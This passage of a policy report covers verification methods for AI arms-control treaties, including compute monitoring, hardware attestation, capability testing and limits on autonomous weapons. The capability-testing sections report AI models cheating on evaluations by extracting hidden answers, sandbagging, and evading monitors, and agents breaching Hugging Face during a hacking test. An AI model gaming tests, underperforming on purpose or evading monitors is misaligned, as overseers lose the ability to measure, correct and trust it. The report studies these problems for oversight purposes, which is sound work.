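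**Network taps** would record data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the calculations and check whether the recorded data fitted the declared job. At 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Taps between individual chips would miss less than taps between servers, but engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most closely guarded connections in the computer. Inspectors could not read encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such recordings that a cluster did only the declared work.

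**Physical sensors.** The third layer combines reruns with the power readings and other measurements described in the previous section. Inspectors would check how many chip-hours the declared work could account for:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is again uncertain. Suppose a developer honestly declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that took 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If inspectors think a skilled team could have reached 50 per cent, they can account for only 56 million of those hours. At the developer's actual utilisation, the remaining 14 million would be enough for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the draft treaty's limit. If inspectors accept 40 per cent from everyone, a more efficient developer could hide a run of similar size. More detailed power measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but might require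 a sensor for every chip.

**Whistleblower programmes.** All relevant employees would regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Inspectors could ask employees whether the official declaration matched what they knew. A large project has many potential informants. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

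If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a government would choose its most loyal staff for a secret project. AI systems that take over engineering work could also make the team smaller.

**Interviews.** Inspectors would question employees only on agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could abuse them.

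**National intelligence.** Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a third country may be unable to check an agency's claims. The measures developers take to protect their models from theft also make it harder for a rival's spies to find violations.

The layers provide the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. But a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and might leave little for spies to find. A hidden flaw in a widely used chip could also affect several technical layers.

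Baker and colleagues also limited their work to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the lower end of that range, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The layers might therefore work better for a limit near the frontier than for the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Ruling out a run and authenticating a test

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approached the problem through three tasks: locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs, and confirming that test results are authentic. The first relies on the registers and inspections described earlier.

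To rule out a large run, inspectors would first exclude sites that could not carry one out. Each remaining site would keep a record of its chips' work, and inspectors would confirm as much of it as they could. They would then calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who briefly saw a developer's code could match known jobs to power readings and use the matches to train a better detector.

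The third task is needed because a developer could submit a harmless model for testing and use a more dangerous one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would run both the test and the deployed model inside a protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and compare fingerprints of their code and weights. This environment is meant to hide data from the computer's owner and produce a signed statement of which program ran. Nvidia offers it as Confidential Computing.

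Britain's AI Security Institute has used this type of technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But the partners in the pilot were cooperating, whereas a treaty's checks have to work even if the government that owns the computer wants to forge the result.

### Proving a calculation with cryptography

A cryptographic proof could let an inspector confirm that a calculation was correct without rerunning it. The developer's computer turns the calculation into a long series of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold, which the inspector can check quickly. In a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector learns that a statement is true but nothing else about the secret data behind it. The statement might be that training on data with one fingerprint produced a model with another.

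Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. Shavit judged in 2023 that such methods could not yet scale to the largest models. The following year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving that a model had been trained correctly. For an image-recognition model with 10 million weights, Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. If the step itself took a hundredth of a second, producing the proof took 90,000 times as long. At that rate, proving a 100-day run would take about 25,000 years on the same amount of hardware. Proving just 300 of 100,000 segments would still take 270 times as much computation as the original run.

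Proofs are closer to practical use for inference. In another 2024 paper, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a random sample of 300 answers one after another would take about three days. That could be useful for checking whether a company was running the model it had declared, though frontier models are much larger.

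A valid cryptographic proof shows that a declared calculation took place, but it does not rule out undeclared work. The same owner could have trained a second model without producing a proof.

### What an inspection reveals

An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, suggests asking what else an inspector learns while observing a declared activity, and whether a violation would be detected soon enough to matter. The first question raises a serious problem for reruns, because the inspector's computer has to load the developer's weights and data.

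Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside world. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the developer would control the surrounding room and check everything that left it. The developer would first give the inspectors only fingerprints of the training record, then load the actual files inside the cluster.

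If each test produced only a pass or a fail, 300 tests would reveal at most 300 bits. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.1 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way. But an unexplained failure would give the two governments little to discuss. Human inspectors who could see intermediate results would be better at investigating a failure, though they would remember what they saw. An AI inspector might eventually do the same work and have its memory erased afterwards, but both governments would then need to trust it too.

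To check inference, inspectors need to rerun it using stored prompts and answers, which may contain medical questions, company secrets or military plans. Keeping these records for inspection creates a collection that spies would want to steal, even if the inspectors never read it.

### Tampering and trust in hardware

An owner has unlimited time alone with its chips. Shavit accepted that a determined state could use that time to defeat a chip's protection, and relied on physical inspections to find the damage. Inspectors could also seal servers in packaging that shows whether it has been opened, and watch the servers with cameras.

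Some attacks don't alter the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main processor and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could forge the signed statements that Nvidia's Confidential Computing relies on. Once someone has the keys, a signed statement no longer shows which program ran. Cameras and sealed servers might deter such an attack.

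The hardware may also contain a weakness from the start. Chinese inspectors might suspect that an American company had hidden a function in its chips, and American inspectors would have the same concern about Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing their circuits with the published design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and inspectors would still have to check that the design itself contained no hidden function.

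Inspectors can match the developer's results most closely by rerunning the work on the same type of chip, which is a problem if they don't trust that chip. They could adapt the code to a chip they do trust and accept larger rounding differences. They could also simulate the original chip in software, but one expert interviewed for the paper estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. A segment that 1,000 H100s could rerun in 42 minutes would then take 293 days on equivalent hardware.

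Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. They can be simple, both parties can examine them, and their designers do not have to sacrifice security for speed. But the developer would worry that a rival's device might steal data or sabotage the site. To reduce that risk, the parties could agree on a single open design, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet.

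### Time and money

Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. Their most hopeful estimate, from November 2024, was for a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicated with. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

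The research budgets that Baker and colleagues list are small compared with the cost of chips. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for secure processors of this kind, and expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related hardware under a programme announced in 2025. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a permanent security flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

The overhead of the checks will also affect whether states accept them. Snapshots interrupt training, checkpoints can take up terabytes each, and reruns occupy chips. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilot programmes, then asking leading security experts to attack the designs before manufacturers produce them in large numbers. Engineers can correct some firmware after a chip has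 left the factory, but they usually cannot repair a flaw in its circuits.

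## Limiting what a model can do in tests

Inspectors can learn from an honest training record how a developer made a model, but not what the model can do. Reinhold suggested a more direct check, in which the parties would agree on test inputs and the answers a compliant system must give. His example was a program that recognises tanks. Inspectors could show it the agreed photographs and compare its answers with the expected ones, without seeing its weights or training data. If an agreement allowed programs to pick out tanks but not people, some of the photographs would show infantry, and the program would have to report no target in them.

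Limiting ability is attractive for general-purpose models too, because ability is a more direct measure of danger than training computation. A ban on models that can break into a well-defended network would cover both a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one distilled from it. Better training methods would not weaken the ban in the way they weaken a FLOP limit, by letting developers build more capable models with the same computation.

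The main defect of limits based on test results is that inspectors can test a model only once it exists, when its owner may already have copied or used it. Developers can test checkpoints during training, and a computation threshold can identify which training runs need these tests, but a checkpoint is already a working model. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

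### What agreed inputs can show

Passing a test on agreed inputs proves little about other inputs. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, distinguishes testing from verification as software engineers use the terms. Testing means trying a system in several conditions and looking for defects, while verification means arguing convincingly that the system will not misbehave in a very broad range of conditions. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so nobody can test them all.

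Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine-learning developers have traditionally assumed nobody is trying to distort the training or the test. Arms control inspectors have to assume that somebody is. A party that knew the agreed photographs could train its program to answer those correctly and still select people as targets in the field. Inspectors could make this harder by drawing photographs at random from a large pool and keeping the choice secret until the test. That might be enough for a tank recogniser, which performs only one task. A general-purpose model can do far more than any list of inputs covers, so evaluators give it a sample of difficult tasks and report a score.

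### Ten attempts at a network attack

A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one evaluation, a model completed a simulated network attack, designed by Britain's AI Security Institute, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is a measured success rate of 30 per cent, but ten attempts are too few to pin down the true rate. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is:

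*P*(*k*) = [10! ÷ (*k*! × (10 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

If the true rate were just under 7 per cent, the chance of 3 or more successes would be only 2.5 per cent, and the chance of 3 or fewer would be the same if the true rate were just over 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 7 to 65 per cent.

Suppose a treaty banned any model that completes the attack more than half the time. The table uses the same kind of interval to show which test results would be enough to decide whether a model is banned.

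| Attempts | Successes that show compliance | Successes that settle nothing | Successes that show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 |
| 100 | 0–39 | 40–60 | 61–100 |
| 1,000 | 0–468 | 469–531 | 532–1,000 |

The result of 3 in 10 falls in the middle column. The treaty would have to specify whether such an uncertain result counts as compliance, and repeating the test would reduce the uncertainty. A limit of one half may also be too high. If failures do not alert the defenders, an attacker whose model succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries.

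### When the model cheats

More attempts do not help if the evaluators disagree about what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, expresses ability as a "50% time horizon". It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *b* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

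In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
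| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a treaty set the limit at 24 hours, the model would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. Even an agreed rule might not settle whether the model was legal, because 24 hours lies inside both intervals METR could calculate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. Cheating adds to an already large error. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

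Whether a test should count cheating as success depends on the danger being limited. A model that gains access to hidden source code has shown a skill useful for attacking computer networks, so a limit on hacking ability should probably count it. The same trick is little evidence of whether a model can carry out a research project. Counting every cheat as a failure would also allow a developer to bring a model's score below a treaty limit by letting it cheat. Evaluators can close the loopholes and run the tasks again, but they then have to show that the repaired tasks are as difficult as the old ones.

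### When the test software changes

Evaluators connect a model to a test through a program called a harness, which presents the tasks, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored very differently with different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

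| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts. Changing it moved the score by up to 45 percentage points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter. A legal limit of 80 per cent would allow Astra under one harness and ban it under the other, although the weights are identical. News reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol; TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the standard harness.

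ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. OpenAI objects that this handicaps models trained to retain their reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

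An inspector needs to know the most that a rival's armed forces could get out of a model, so there is a case for testing it with the best harness available. But a developer that wants a high score today would want a low one under a treaty, and might withhold its best harness. Outsiders may also find a better one later. Strands Agents, which supplies such software, claims that its own harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents has an interest in this result, which would need independent confirmation before anyone relied on it. If the claim is right, a model that passed an inspection could exceed the limit months later with no change to its weights. A certificate of compliance can therefore become outdated, even though the legal threshold stays valid as training improves.

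Negotiators could agree on a fixed harness, settings and computation limit, then retest approved models whenever a better harness appeared. Repeat tests would be affordable, since Astra's run at maximum effort with the standard harness cost about $26,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips for a large training run.

### How OpenAI judged a model "Critical"

AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

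- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a number, so an evaluator has to decide how many systems are "many", how much protection is enough and when an attack is new. The threshold for self-improvement does include one measurable test, which is met if AI has, for several months, cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024. However, evaluators could measure this only after the acceleration had happened.

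On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

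The test scores alone could not have settled the question. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists OpenAI's results as 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities, and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. Experts also watched Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it linked several flaws into an attack that ran commands when somebody opened a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI weighed all this evidence. A sceptic could argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and the framework offers no way to resolve the disagreement.

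For a company deciding on precautions, that may not matter much, because designating a model too early causes only some delay. A government that accused a rival of breaking a treaty would need stronger evidence. The August announcement suggests that a treaty could require precautions as soon as tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and reserve penalties for cases where tests prove it. Under the earlier limit of one success in two, 3 successes in 10 attempts would trigger tighter security and a longer test, but would not justify an accusation.

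The company also controls the decision and its consequences. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient, and began releasing the model on 3 September. Meanwhile, it had started to rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version for not specifying how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as a model approaches it, but treaty partners would not let one party do so alone.

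### Leaked questions and wrong scores

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench had another weakness. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test's vulnerabilities during training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, Astra scored 100 per cent on the old set and 39 per cent on the new one, while Sol scored 78.5 and 11.5 per cent.

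Leaked questions may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws may have been harder to exploit. Either would be a problem under a treaty, because a leaked test could make a harmless model look dangerous and a harder test could let a dangerous one pass. Using both sets on the same older model, as OpenAI did with Sol, at least lets inspectors compare the two sets.

Evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI set up a health test wrongly and corrected Astra's scores nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because datasets and scoring methods change. Errors in an answer key can make a limit meaningless. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score about 90 per cent and will not breach a limit of 95.

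A treaty needs a fixed test so that scores can be compared from year to year, but developers and models learn from a fixed test. Inspectors could write new questions for each inspection, include some unpublished old ones to keep scores comparable, and let experts from both sides check the answers afterwards.

### Models that underperform

A model may also do worse in a test than it would in use, which evaluators call sandbagging. The developer can arrange this, or the model can recognise that it is being tested and underperform. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

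Evaluators can try to catch sandbagging by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It added that cleaner results from a later model could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when told to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI called for ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

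OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which its staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is reassuring for customers but offers little comfort to an arms control inspector, because a government hiding a forbidden ability would give its model the same instructions.

An inspector can sometimes uncover a hidden ability by training the model further. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples of the task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. But an inspector would need permission to retrain the model and good examples of the dangerous task. A state might also train its model to resist such attempts. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible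 to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

As a fallback, OpenAI's framework proposes assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's full abilities. A treaty could adopt this rule, but it would need a method for calculating the estimate, and the model's owner would argue for a lower number. Researchers are also trying to work out a model's abilities from its internal calculations. Fujimoto and Benz judge that this work is not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

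### Testing a rival's model

During a test, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the inspector wants to keep the questions from the developer, who could train the model to fail them. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A demanding test on biological weapons would reveal part of what the inspecting state knows about making them. To test hacking, inspectors could use old vulnerabilities, which the model may have seen, or undisclosed ones (zero-days), which they would have to reveal. Even in OpenAI's test on known vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two zero-days, which the company then had to report to the software's maintainers.

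The protected chips described in the previous section, which could confirm that the tested model is the one in use, might also keep both sides' information secret. But a fixed list of questions would not allow the retraining that can uncover hidden abilities. To make such retraining possible, Scher and Thiergart consider placing inspectors inside a trusted data centre or building an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both governments trust to experiment on the model and report only the result. This bot does not yet exist, and it would have to resist manipulation by the model it was testing.

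Inspectors would also need the right to report what they found. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Scher and Thiergart expect the security problems to be easier to solve than the scientific problem of designing tests that measure what they are supposed to. In the meantime, they suggest that governments compare test results with what they can observe of how a rival uses its AI. A sudden rise in factory automation or new military equipment might reveal a model far stronger than its declared score. Such a model would be much harder to spot if its owner used it only for hacking or for developing the next model.

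## Limiting the weapons that AI controls

A drone that chooses its own targets can use a model far too small for any limit on large-scale training to catch. Suppose a program needs 10 billion operations to look for vehicles in one photograph. Training takes about three times as many per photograph, so 300 passes through a set of 100,000 photographs would need:

3 × 10¹⁰ × 300 × 10⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

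One AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the computation in under 40 minutes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval only above 10²² FLOP, about 11,000 times as much computation. The drone would need 300 billion operations a second to check 30 images a second in flight, and a phone processor can perform that many.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A person still activates it but may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A remotely piloted drone can have the same camera, motors and explosive charge. Its owner could make it autonomous with a software update, and an inspector counting drones would see no difference. Effectors such as warheads are harder to change because a software update can't alter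 their weight.

### Why some limits lasted

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article with the same title as Reinhold's chapter, examines why some attempts to limit weapons succeeded. Lamberth and Scharre, who wrote both the article and the CNAS survey, argue that states first have to want a limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is and how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear arsenals, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them.

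The limit also has to be workable, which for Lamberth and Scharre means a clear rule, armed forces able to obey it, a way to check on rivals, and few states whose agreement is essential. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint both countries had shown towards cities collapsed. Autonomous weapons could cause similar accidents regularly. If they misidentified one target in a hundred, 10,000 attacks would produce about a hundred mistakes.

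Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only in projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the ban technically did not cover. Nvidia's A800 chip similarly fell outside the American export rule of 2022.

According to Lamberth and Scharre, fear of retaliation matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding, which makes little difference. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Simple rules usually hold best, as the CNAS survey also found, but the US–Soviet treaties worked despite having complicated rules. Those treaties had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime.

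The successful ban on blinding lasers complicates the case for measurable limits, because it covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. Its success may owe much to the low military value of such lasers, and drones are much more valuable. Lamberth and Scharre also think it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces do not yet rely on, and the chance to do so for autonomous weapons may be running out. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, describes growing concern about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

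### Measuring the weapon

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, even if the concern is the AI itself. Negotiators took the same approach to missiles in the INF Treaty. The table applies this idea to seven properties of an autonomous weapon.

| Property | How inspectors could measure it | Main weakness |
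|---|---|---|
| Number | Count weapons at bases and factories | Owners can arm civilian drones |
| Range | Watch test flights, measure fuel or battery capacity | A larger battery may fit the same drone |
| Payload | Weigh the warhead | A small charge can kill a person |
| Duration | Measure battery capacity, seal a timer | Software timers are easy to change |
| Area | Calculate from speed, endurance and field of view | Many weapons together can cover a large area |
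| Target type | Examine the sensors, test with dummy targets | Software decides what a camera looks for |
| Communication link | Examine the radio, block it during a test | A working link does not prove that a person is using it |

The area a weapon can search depends on three of its physical features:

area = speed × width of view × time in the air

A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour, scans a strip 500 metres wide and has a 15-minute battery can search 12.5 square kilometres. A thousand of them could search 12,500 square kilometres, more than the area of Jamaica. A limit on the area each drone can search would therefore need a limit on the number of drones as well.

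The types of target a weapon can attack are easier to control through its sensors than through its software. A weapon whose only sensor is a receiver for radar signals cannot single out a person, but a weapon with a camera might be able to after a software update, whatever targets its owner has declared.

To check whether a drone needs its communication link, inspectors could block its radio on a test range and see whether it still attacked a dummy target. The result would be convincing only if the drone behaved the same way in battle. Its software could recognise the test range by the coordinates and hold back the attack there, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced their emissions. Armies also have a strong reason to cheat, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when an enemy jams the signal.

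Lamberth and Scharre mention the simple option of dealing with swarms of small drones that attack people by banning all armed small drones, with or without AI. Inspectors would not have to examine any software. But the ban would have poor prospects by Lamberth and Scharre's own criteria, because small drones are useful and cheap, many states and armed groups have them, and anyone can fix a grenade to a civilian model.

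Physical limits look more promising for uncrewed warships and large combat aircraft, because fewer states can build them and they are harder to hide. The parties could count every armed, uncrewed ship as autonomous, even if its owner said a person controlled it remotely. Like New START's bomber rule, this rule would sometimes be inaccurate, but two inspectors would get the same number.

Compliance with some rules of conduct is measurable too. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships. If a rule set a minimum distance, each navy could measure that distance with its own radar. They warn that this approach fails where outsiders can't observe the behaviour, as in nuclear command and control, and that an update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight.

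### Treaty clauses and weaker classifiers

Reinhold suggested adding clauses on AI to existing weapons treaties. One advantage is that the parties have already agreed on definitions and, in some cases, inspections. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990, for example, limited each of two groups of states to 20,000 battle tanks. A clause could have capped tanks able to fire without a crew at a smaller number. Inspectors could have looked for seats and controls, but a tank that has them can also run software that aims and fires its gun. Also, few suitable treaties remain. Russia withdrew from the European treaty in 2023 and NATO's members suspended it, while the INF Treaty and New START have ended.

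He also suggested limiting what a classifier can do. A weapon's software might be allowed to recognise people but not to distinguish combatants from civilians. Inspectors could test this with 1,000 photographs, half of soldiers and half of civilians. A program that could only guess would label between 469 and 531 correctly in about 95 per cent of such tests, so a score of 700 would be good evidence of a breach.

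A score near 500 would prove much less, because the program's ability might be hidden. Recognition software typically turns each image into several hundred numbers before classifying it, and those numbers may already reflect details such as uniforms and rifles. With 512 numbers, a simple add-on for identifying combatants would need only 513 weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up about one kilobyte, and the owner could install them as soon as the inspectors left.

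The cap might also make a weapon more dangerous, because the weapon might be unable to tell civilians from combatants. The law of war requires armed forces to make that distinction, so the cap makes sense only with a second rule that a human must approve any attack on a person. Checking compliance with the second rule requires finding out what controls the trigger.

### Inspecting the AI inside a weapon

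*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed ways to verify limits on AI-controlled weapons without showing a rival all of a weapon's software. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, targeting and firing, each with its own programs. Mittelsteadt would divide these subsystems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume contain AI.

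Under a rule that only humans may decide to use force, the firing system would be a verification zone. Inspectors would check it for AI and trace where its instructions came from. The drone would fail the inspection if a quarantine zone could send the firing system a command to fire. Designers could prevent this by leaving out any physical connection between the two zones or by building a "checkpoint", a short program that blocks forbidden instructions. A checkpoint could let the navigation AI send target coordinates but accept the command to fire only from a human.

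In a remotely operated drone, however, an inspector can trace the firing command only as far as a radio receiver. The inspector can confirm that the firing system obeys only commands signed with a certain key, but a computer on the ground could hold the key and sign the commands. The inspection would have to include the control station, and even there the inspector could confirm only that someone pressed a button. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide in this way, so manufacturers might have to introduce the zones gradually in new designs.

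A less intrusive method is to look for AI chips. If the firing system has no AI chips and no link to other systems, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey estimate that specialised chips would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years. But he recognised that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests. He recommended the method only as a first check.

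Software can change after either kind of inspection. To detect changes, Mittelsteadt proposes comparing digital fingerprints of the code, and suggests fitting the weapon with a device that regularly transmits the code's current fingerprint. But every update changes the fingerprint, even a harmless repair, and the transmissions could reveal the weapon's position.

Inspectors could instead keep a copy of the code, scrambled so that it still runs but nobody can read it. At the time, the best scrambling techniques took about a day to crack, according to the US military research agency DARPA.

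A third method would measure the faint electromagnetic radiation that a running computer emits. A sensor trained on an approved weapon's normal emissions would flag any new patterns. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research that detected malware this way more than 99 per cent of the time. He adds that the readings could reveal a change but not identify an algorithm, and that worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming could disturb them. Jamming is common where armies use drones.

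Lamberth and Scharre point out that continuous monitoring also carries a danger, because a routine update on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert that other states might take as a sign of a violation.

Mittelsteadt borrows his standard of success from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, who wanted inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. That was realistic for missiles, which take months or years to build. If an army can update the software on thousands of drones in an afternoon, a yearly inspection does not meet Nitze's standard. Lamberth and Scharre mention the option of putting the approved code in read-only memory, so that changing it means replacing a part. This would slow cheating, but it would also stop an army from repairing a flaw quickly during a war.

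### Recognising AI by its answers

Reinhold also suggested detecting AI by the approximate nature of its outputs. A simple conventional program might sound an alarm whenever a reading exceeded a fixed value. A neural network usually calculates a score, such as 0.93 for "tank", which can shift irregularly when the image changes slightly. Inspectors could feed a weapon's computer thousands of nearly identical images and study the pattern of its answers.

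An owner could easily obscure that pattern by rounding the scores or reporting only "target" and "no target". Conventional tracking software also produces approximate outputs, because it estimates positions from noisy readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's later experiments separated AI training from other work using power readings from a data-centre chip, but did not test a weapon's computer.

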